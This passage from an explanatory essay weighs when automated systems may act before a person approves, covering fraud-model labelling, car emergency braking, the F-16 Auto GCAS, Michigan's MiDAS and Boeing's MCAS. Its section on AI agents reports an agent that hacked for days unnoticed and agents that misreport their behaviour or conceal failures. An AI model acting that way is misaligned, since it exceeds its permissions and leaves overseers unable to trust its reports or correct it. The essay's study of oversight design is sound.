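| Cardholder's reply to an alert | Often within minutes | Those suspicious enough to trigger an alert | A thief replies, or the cardholder doesn't recognize a purchase |
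| Investigator's finding | Usually within a day or so | The riskiest few, plus other recent payments on the same cards | The cardholder misremembers |
| Later dispute | Days or weeks | Any payment that went through | The cardholder overlooks a fraud, or disputes a forgotten purchase |

Most payments never get an explicit answer from any of these sources. According to *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017), the company typically counts a payment as genuine once enough time has passed without a dispute, perhaps a month, and adds it to the data that trains its fraud model. If a thief tests a stolen card with a £2 purchase that the cardholder never notices, that purchase will enter the training data as genuine.

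A bank that waits longer before counting payments as genuine will mislabel fewer frauds, but its model will learn from older ones, and thieves change their methods. Text alerts avoid some of the delay, and the Fraud Detection Handbook notes that they also get more answers.

### An experiment with late and selective answers

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how a model should combine the answers that arrive quickly with those that arrive later. They used more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and simulated a fraud department's work day by day. Each day the model ranked the new payments, and investigators checked the 100 riskiest cards. The model received the correct answers for those cards the same day, and for all other payments a week later.

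The investigators' answers are recent but cover only cards that already looked suspicious, while the delayed answers cover every payment but are a week out of date. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a separate model on each set of answers and averaged the two scores, because the delayed answers would far outnumber the investigators' if the two were pooled. The larger of the two payment datasets had roughly 180,000 payments a day.

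The table gives average results for the larger dataset, from 2014 and 2015. The last column is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen fraudulent payment higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one.

| Answers used for training | Fraudulent cards among the 100 checked | Ranking of all payments |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed answers only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled | 25 | 0.91 |
| All answers from the past week, with no delay | 30 | 0.96 |
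| Investigators' answers only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Both, in separate models | 37 | 0.94 |

No bank could have the answers in the third row, because it would have to know the truth about every payment at once. Yet the model trained on those answers found fewer fraudulent cards than the one trained only on investigators' answers, which had specialized in telling fraudulent payments from legitimate ones that also look suspicious. The specialized model was the worst at ranking payments in general. A bank could use it to choose which cards to investigate, but shouldn't treat its scores as the probability of fraud for ordinary payments.

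Keeping the models separate also worked better when the delay was 15 days. However, the simulation has to treat the final records as correct, so a fraud that no cardholder reported counts as a legitimate payment in every row.

### Letting a few suspect payments through

All the payments in the experiment had passed the company's first checks. The company had refused the others, so nobody could wait for a dispute to find out whether they were fraudulent. A model trained on approved payments therefore learns from a skewed sample, and the problem gets worse if the company uses that model to decide which payments to decline.

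Suppose the first few purchases from a new online pharmacy are fraudulent, and the model starts declining all payments to it. After that, there are no completed purchases for customers to dispute or leave undisputed. The pharmacy's later customers may all be honest, but the model will get little evidence of this. Replies to alerts provide part of the missing evidence, though some customers will ignore the message and pay another way.

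Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of cases it underrepresents. If a sample contains half of all large payments but only a tenth of small ones, each small payment counts five times as much as a large one. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied this correction to the investigators' answers, the model found an average of 26 fraudulent cards among the 100 checked, down from 32. Payments enter that sample because they look fraudulent, so the correction reduced the influence of the examples most useful for finding fraud.

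They then repeated the test with payments picked at random from those above €500. This sample was skewed too, but only by the amount of the payment, and the correction worked.

A bank can approve a small random share of the payments it would otherwise stop, which gives it a sample whose bias it knows how to correct. If it approves 2% of them, each one represents 50 similar payments. The €500 test supports the principle, although it didn't involve releasing payments that a bank had refused.

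In the earlier cost example, blocking was worthwhile above a fraud probability of 3.6%. Suppose a bank's model scores 100,000 payments a month at 5%. The bank blocks the card for all but 2,000 of them, which it chooses at random and lets through. Cardholders later report 40 of those 2,000 as fraudulent, or 2%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 1.4% and 2.6%, which is below 3.6%, so the bank should stop blocking these payments. That would save it and its customers about £670,000 a month.

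If the model had been right, about 100 of the 2,000 payments would have been fraudulent. Letting the payments through would have cost £11,500 more than blocking them, which is a modest price for checking a decision the bank makes 100,000 times a month.

The bank has to choose at random which flagged payments to release. If employees chose, they would pick the ones that looked legitimate, and the results would overstate how often the model flags legitimate payments. The bank can still limit its losses by releasing a smaller share of large payments and giving each one more weight in the results. Because it is knowingly exposing some customers to fraud, it should refund them without argument.

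Asking investigators to check a random selection of payments would avoid that exposure, but it would take their time away from riskier ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider a similar idea, in which investigators check the payments the model would learn most from, and reject it as unrealistic for the same reason.

### A prevented crash or a needless stop

After emergency braking, there may be nobody who can say whether it was needed. The driver may know whether there was an obstacle, but often can't know whether they would have avoided it on their own.

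Suppose two cars brake automatically from 50 km/h to a standstill, one because a child ran in front of it and the other because its software mistook a shadow for an obstacle. If the cars record only speed and braking, the two records can look identical, each showing a sudden stop and no collision.

Researchers can use video from a forward-facing camera to check whether anything was in the car's path in the seconds before the automatic braking. If nothing was, the activation was false. If there was an obstacle, they still have to work out whether the car would have hit it without the system's help, which requires data on the car's speed, its distance from the obstacle and what the driver was doing.

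For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h starts to brake automatically 15 metres from a stopped van, and the driver presses the brake pedal 0.2 seconds later. Without the system, full braking by the driver would have stopped the car in about 13.5 metres, including the distance covered in those 0.2 seconds, so the automatic braking was unnecessary even though the obstacle was real. If the driver had taken 0.5 seconds to press the pedal, the car would have hit the van at about 25 km/h without the system.

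Even this calculation may be wrong, because the driver may have pressed the pedal only after feeling the car brake. The recording shows when the driver reacted but not why. Footage showing the driver's eyes on the road beforehand would help, but it wouldn't prove what the driver was about to do.

### Comparing cars with and without automatic braking

Researchers can compare large groups of cars instead of judging individual events. The biggest such comparison comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which 11 carmakers and NHTSA share data. MITRE, a non-profit research organization, runs it as an independent third party.

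PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) used equipment records from nine carmakers for 98 million vehicles. MITRE matched these records by vehicle identification number with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023, and identified 7.7 million vehicles that had been in crashes.

The researchers couldn't simply count crashes, because they didn't know how far each car had driven. They used a second type of crash to allow for this, in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. A car that spends more time in traffic will suffer more of these, whether or not it has AEB. The researchers then compared how often cars with and without AEB hit the vehicle ahead, relative to how often another vehicle hit them:

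| | Car hit the vehicle ahead | Another vehicle hit the car from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The ratio is 58% lower for cars with AEB, but this overstates the effect, because those cars also tend to be newer and may have different drivers. After adjusting for factors such as model year, driver age, weather and speed limit, PARTS put the reduction in front-to-rear crashes at 49%. The margin of error, about one percentage point either way, accounts for chance but not for mistakes in the adjustments.

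AEB also improved over time, with the reduction rising from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models. For frontal crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, the reduction was only 9%, with a plausible range of 3% to 14%.

Models that had failed NHTSA's consumer braking tests prevented fewer real crashes than average, which is some evidence that track tests measure something useful. AEB was also about four percentage points less effective for each additional 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight, though PARTS could not fully separate the effect of weight from other differences between vehicles.

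PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) is a follow-up that used the same data to look at injuries. AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%, and those with fatal or serious injuries by 41.8%. PARTS suggests that the smaller effect on the worst crashes may be partly due to very high speeds and impaired drivers, which AEB isn't designed to handle. The study can't distinguish crashes that AEB prevented from those it made milder, because a crash that causes a bruise instead of a broken leg also drops out of the count of serious crashes.

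The newest study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looks for conditions in which AEB may work badly. It asks what share of the cars in each type of crash had AEB:

| Road | Share with AEB among cars that hit the vehicle ahead | Share with AEB among cars that another vehicle hit from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 20.6% | 38.2% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% |
| Straight | 20.5% | 37.9% |
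| Curved | 25.4% | 37.3% |

On dry roads, AEB is much less common among cars that hit the vehicle ahead than among cars in the comparison group. On ice, the difference is small, as one would expect if AEB prevents fewer crashes there. Poor grip or obscured sensors could explain this, but PARTS warns that regional differences in how many cars have AEB may account for part of it. AEB's estimated effect was also smaller for older drivers, falling from 52% for drivers under 25 to 35% for those aged 75 and over in the 2025 study.

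### What the crash figures leave out

PARTS knew which cars were built with AEB, but not whether it was switched on or had activated in a particular crash. The 49% is therefore an average for cars that have the system, including any whose owners had turned it off, and doesn't show whether the brakes worked as intended in any one crash.

Every car with AEB in the study also had forward collision warning, so the 49% may include crashes that drivers avoided by responding to the warning. That makes it weaker evidence for letting the machine act first than it seems.

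The figures also depend on which crashes people report to the police. If AEB slows a car enough to turn a serious collision into a scratched bumper that nobody reports, the study counts the crash as prevented, when the actual benefit was making it less severe.

The largest gap is in false positives, because a needless stop that causes no collision never reaches a police report. If a needless stop causes a collision, the car behind usually hits the one that braked, and that crash enters the comparison group. There it counts as evidence that cars with AEB spend more time in traffic, which makes AEB look better.

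If needless braking made other vehicles hit cars with AEB 5% more often, the true reduction in front-to-rear crashes would be about 46% rather than the estimated 49%, and the extra collisions would not show up anywhere as a harm. The 2026 study mentions more recent PARTS research, based on the distance each vehicle had travelled, that supports its choice of comparison group. This makes a large error of this kind unlikely, but the crash figures still can't be used to work out how often cars brake needlessly.

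PARTS plans to add data that cars transmit, which could show whether AEB was on and whether it activated. The data could also help researchers find needless stops, if it included braking that didn't end in a crash.

### From results to thresholds

Banks can act quickly on their results. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the company usually retrains its model at the end of each day. Investigators add rules when they discover a new type of fraud and remove those that cause too many false alerts.

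To check its action threshold, a bank should look at the payments that score just above it, because the fraud rate across all blocked payments can be high even when the threshold is too low. Suppose 12% of all blocked payments are fraudulent, well above the 3.6% at which blocking is worthwhile. If only 2% of the payments just above the threshold are fraudulent, the bank should let those payments through.

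The bank also needs to know how much fraud there was to find. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give the example of investigators who check 100 cards and find 40 fraudulent ones on a day when there were only 50. Their 40% success rate understates how well they did, because they found 80% of the fraudulent cards. The bank can't calculate the 80% on the day because it learns the total only later, once cardholders have reported the rest.

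Carmakers learn more slowly. MITRE (2025) says they refine their systems partly using PARTS research. But the crash data in the January 2025 study ended in September 2023, and the August 2026 study used the same crashes. By then carmakers had been selling newer models for years, possibly with different sensors and software.

An engineer also can't determine where to set the braking threshold from crash reductions alone. If a manufacturer lowered the threshold, the PARTS figures would reflect most of the crashes avoided but few of the extra needless stops. The engineer needs data on both, especially in borderline cases, where a slightly higher threshold would have kept the car from braking.

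### Supervising error rates instead of decisions

People who can't review every decision can still monitor how often the machine is wrong by checking a random sample afterward. Suppose a bank's staff investigate 400 randomly chosen card blocks a day and normally find that about 12% stopped a real fraud. The daily figure will usually vary between 9% and 15% by chance. If it falls to 6% after a software update, something has probably gone wrong, and staff can override the new settings by restoring the old version before the next day's customers are affected.

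Checking 400 blocks at two minutes each takes less than two eight-hour shifts. The sample is almost equally precise whether the bank blocks 10,000 cards a day or a million, so this kind of supervision, unlike reviewing every decision, doesn't become harder as the number of decisions grows.

Sampling is much less effective at finding missed frauds. At the European rate of one fraudulent card payment in 6,500, a random sample of 400 payments a day would include a fraud about once every 16 days. The bank has to rely on cardholders to dispute payments instead, so it may take weeks to notice a fault that makes the software miss frauds, compared with a day for one that blocks honest customers.

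An overall error rate can also hide a problem that affects few people. If the software starts blocking nearly all payments by customers from one small country, and they account for 1% of all blocks, the daily sample will include about four of those blocks. The bank needs to identify in advance the groups it has reason to worry about and take separate, larger samples for them.

Car manufacturers have an even greater advantage over their customers in detecting errors. Suppose a model brakes without cause once every 100,000 kilometres. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year will experience this about once in seven years, too rarely to notice if the rate doubles. A fleet of 100,000 such cars will have about 41 false activations a day. If an update raises that to 82, the manufacturer could tell within a day or two, provided the cars send back recordings and someone classifies them. People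 can review a few dozen short videos a day, even though nobody could have supervised those braking decisions in the second or two that each one took.

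## Decisions that fail one of the four conditions

A card block is easy to reverse, and there is no time to ask anyone before emergency braking, so each clearly meets at least one of the four conditions. Other systems completely fail one or more of the conditions, but a few of them still work well.

### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

In May 2016, a student pilot blacked out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the jet level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021).

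Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path the jet would follow if a recovery began at that moment, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come within a safety margin of the ground, the system takes over. It always rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control once the jet is clear. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground.

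A needless 5 g pull-up could also kill, for example if another jet were flying close above. According to Shapiro in *Point of Recovery*, a US Air Force article, Auto GCAS must meet three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. It doesn't act if the jet is landing, refuelling in the air or flying too slowly, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed, even if that means missing a real danger.

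To apply the rule against interfering, the designers had to know when pilots would act on their own. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery doesn't count as a nuisance if it starts within the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

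The system therefore acts when an alert pilot would already have pulled up, but while recovery is still possible. By then, the pilot's inaction is strong evidence that the threat is real, so *p* in the cost formula is close to 1. A car at motorway speed can't wait for this evidence, because it has to brake while an alert driver might still be planning to swerve. The aircraft system can also rely on a map to locate mountains, which a car can't do for other traffic.

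Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off or choose how much protection they want. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account of test flights in 1998, describes how engineers developed the override. At first, pilots could override the autopilot at any time by moving the control stick, but the aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude if they did so for 0.3 seconds. The engineers then blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. This made accidental overrides much less likely, but pilots could still pull up harder, and they could easily cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

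In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. That record is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560. Since entering service in 2014, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 jets, according to Lockheed Martin. The Air Force had expected it to save ten lives over the remaining service life of the F-16.

Hobbs and Li gave the same totals in 2023. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division repeated them as a minimum when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The totals may therefore be out of date. They also leave out any needless recoveries, which matter because pilots can switch the system off. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which one pilot thought a single mistake would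 probably lead pilots to switch it off. A system that put preventing collisions ahead of avoiding needless recoveries might therefore prevent fewer collisions, because pilots might not leave it on.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had far more time to make its decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. Some of the claims were years old, so a few days' delay would have cost the state almost nothing.

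When MiDAS flagged a claim as suspected fraud, it sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account. Many of these accounts were dormant because the claimants no longer received benefits. According to a federal appeals court's summary of the claimants' complaint, the questionnaire didn't explain the suspicion. If a claimant chose certain answers or didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS recorded a finding of deliberate fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that claimants had no opportunity to contest the finding at that point. A letter demanding repayment, penalties and interest was supposed to follow.

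The Associated Press (2017) reported penalties of 400%, set by state law, so someone accused of dishonestly taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest.

The best-known error rate is 93%. It comes from an early review of 22,427 cases, of which 20,965 turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The state's full review came later that year, in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

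| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

By the earlier formula, acting on a finding with a 15% chance of being right makes sense only if a wrongful accusation does less than 18% as much harm as catching a real fraud prevents. Wrongful accusations carried fourfold penalties, so they almost certainly did more harm than that.

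Nearly half of the findings in cases referred to investigators were also wrong. The two reversal rates don't measure how much the investigators helped, because the cases they received may have differed from the rest.

The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. A computer can compare payments with wages, but it can't determine intent from those figures. In other cases, the wage figures were misleading because employers reported them by quarter. Suppose someone earns a total of $6,000 in January and February, loses the job and claims benefits in March. If software spreads the $6,000 evenly over the quarter, the person appears to have earned about $460 a week while claiming to be unemployed.

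The volume of cases did not justify leaving people out of the review. If each of the 40,195 computer-only findings had taken a person an hour to check, about 11 full-time employees could have checked them all over those 22 months. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have a person check the computer's conclusions.

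Claimants could eventually appeal, but appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, and nobody appealed in 62,784 others. An override that depends on the accused person to appeal is of little use if that person hasn't seen the accusation. The agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, according to a court ruling on FindLaw.

Michigan began refunding $20.8 million in 2017. By then, some people had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Some were still failing credit checks in 2024. In January of that year, a court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 claimants, or roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (Michigan Attorney General, 2024) announced that the claimants would receive the money within weeks, more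 than eight years after the automatic findings had stopped.

### An override that pilots couldn't use in time

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

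Pilots could override MCAS in two ways. Thumb switches on the control wheel stopped it and moved the tail back, but MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot released them. Two cutout switches disconnected the tail's motor, after which the pilots had to adjust the tail by turning a wheel by hand.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The pilots used the cutout switches, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel. When they restored electric power to the tail, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157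 people.

Official investigations found that Boeing had expected too much of the override:

- **Information.** Indonesia's transport safety committee concluded in 2019 that Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals and pilot training, which made it harder for the Lion Air crew to understand what was happening.
- **Distraction.** The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to MCAS without simulating the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. In both crashes, the pilots faced several alarms at once.
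- **Time.** A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten.

The override had worked a day before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew had the same problem in the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and landed safely. A third pilot in the cockpit helped them. Investigators disagreed about how much the pilots contributed to the second crash. Ethiopia's final report blamed the repeated MCAS commands. The NTSB agreed that these played a part but argued that the report should also have addressed the crew's failure to control the aircraft's speed.

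Auto GCAS uses the pilot's behaviour as evidence, which MCAS did not do. Auto GCAS acts when an alert pilot would already have done something, so inaction counts as evidence of danger. The Lion Air captain repeatedly pulled the nose up, which was good evidence that MCAS was wrong, but the software started afresh each time. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors, acts only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. US regulators allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020.

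### Why people stop reading approval requests

An AI agent is a program that plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that issue refunds, draft rejection emails to job applicants, pay invoices and publish social media posts. Some need confirmation for every action, while others complete the whole task alone.

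If an agent takes 300 actions a day and the user must confirm each one, checking them properly at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours. Many users will instead start to click "approve" without reading, like the official in the earlier example, so the approvals take up time and prevent almost nothing.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this approval fatigue. They argue that agents weaken the abilities a supervisor needs. The user has to judge whether each step is safe while trying to get a job done, and the agent produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them. When most requests turn out to be harmless, people fall back on mental shortcuts. For example, some experienced programmers assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

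Over time, users may also lose the skills they need to spot a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues trace this idea to a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice people have for the moments when they must step in. Developers can also train later models on users' responses, including approvals given without thought, which may create a feedback loop.

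Some of the evidence comes from aviation, chatbots and users' own accounts, and doesn't show how quickly oversight of agents declines. The work on programmers is more direct but still early. Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses at important points, displays that help users regain an overview, and rotating supervisors before they tire. These measures could improve the quality of approvals, but the user in the example would still have to make 300 a day.

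### What an agent can do without asking

Reversibility offers a way to cut that number, because it varies so much from one action to the next:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | Yes, by deleting it | Act first |
| Add an entry to the user's own calendar | Yes, if the user notices in time | Act first and tell the user |
| Delete a file | Only if a copy remains | Move it to a recovery folder, or ask |
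| Pay a new supplier | Often not | Ask |
| Send an email | Not once someone has read it | Ask |

If only 15 of the 300 actions are hard to undo, checking those takes seven and a half minutes. But whether an action is hard to undo depends on its details. A calendar entry that invites 20 colleagues also sends 20 messages, and a draft that another program sends automatically at 5 p.m. is easy to undo only before then.

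Designers can also make more actions reversible. An email program can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a company can hold an agent's payments until someone reviews them at the end of the day. The agent keeps working in the meantime, and the user can check everything in one sitting. Agent tasks are seldom urgent enough for the delay to matter.

In its 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends limiting what agents can do, requiring a person's approval at important checkpoints and keeping people accountable, according to *A 'human in the loop' isn't enough* (2026), a Straits Times opinion piece by Roy Ka-Wei Lee and Brian Lim. Lee and Lim would let an assistant spend $20 on stationery without asking, but would want it to ask before spending $20,000.

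A spending limit works even when nobody is paying attention. But it has to cap the total as well as each purchase, because an agent limited to $20 per purchase could still spend $20,000 in a thousand purchases.

Limits can fail too, and an override is useless if nobody notices the problem. Lee and Lim cite a Reuters report from July 2026 about an OpenAI agent that had been hacking for days without company officials noticing. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents can misreport their own behaviour, including by concealing failures. A user who reviews actions afterwards should therefore rely, where possible, on records kept by the email program or the bank instead of the agent's summary.

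### Whether one condition can make up for another

| System | High frequency | Time-critical harm | Easy reversibility | Clear outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | No | Yes | No | Mostly |
| MiDAS | No | No | No | Disputed |
| MCAS | No | Sometimes | Only on paper | Yes, from flight recorders |
| Agent drafting or scheduling | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Mostly |
| Agent paying or sending | Yes | Rarely | No | Sometimes |

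As the earlier comparison suggested, a system can work without meeting all four conditions. Auto GCAS rarely has to act, and nobody can undo a pull-up that causes a collision. An agent that drafts emails can work even though its task isn't urgent. But meeting one condition doesn't always make up for failing another, because they concern different things.

High frequency and time-critical harm are reasons not to ask a person first, but they don't make the machine's action better than doing nothing. Easy reversibility helps with that, as does near certainty that the threat is real. Near certainty isn't one of the four conditions, but it explains why Auto GCAS can do without reversibility. As a rule of thumb, a system should act first only if asking would take too much work or too long, and if its mistakes either do little lasting harm or are very rare.

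An agent that pays new suppliers has only the first kind of reason to act without asking, which is that it takes so many actions that asking about each one would be tiresome. But its errors are too expensive and too frequent, so it should ask before making payments and take its other actions without asking. MiDAS had neither kind of reason. Urgency may have partly justified letting MCAS act first, but MCAS relied on one sensor that could fail, and its override took too long to work out.

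Emergency braking is harder to classify. The decision is urgent, but at high speed the system acts on weaker evidence than Auto GCAS does, and it meets the conditions only because a crash usually does much more harm than a needless stop. The same argument would be dangerous if an agency like Michigan's used it, because the agency could justify almost any accusation by exaggerating the harm of fraud.

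Clear outcomes are the hardest condition to do without, because they show whether a system has the other strengths its designers claim. Thorough testing can partly replace them. Engineers could point an F-16 at a mountain hundreds of times and measure how much room the recovery left. Nobody can test in this way whether a claimant meant to deceive, so Michigan needed people to examine the cases before it imposed penalties.
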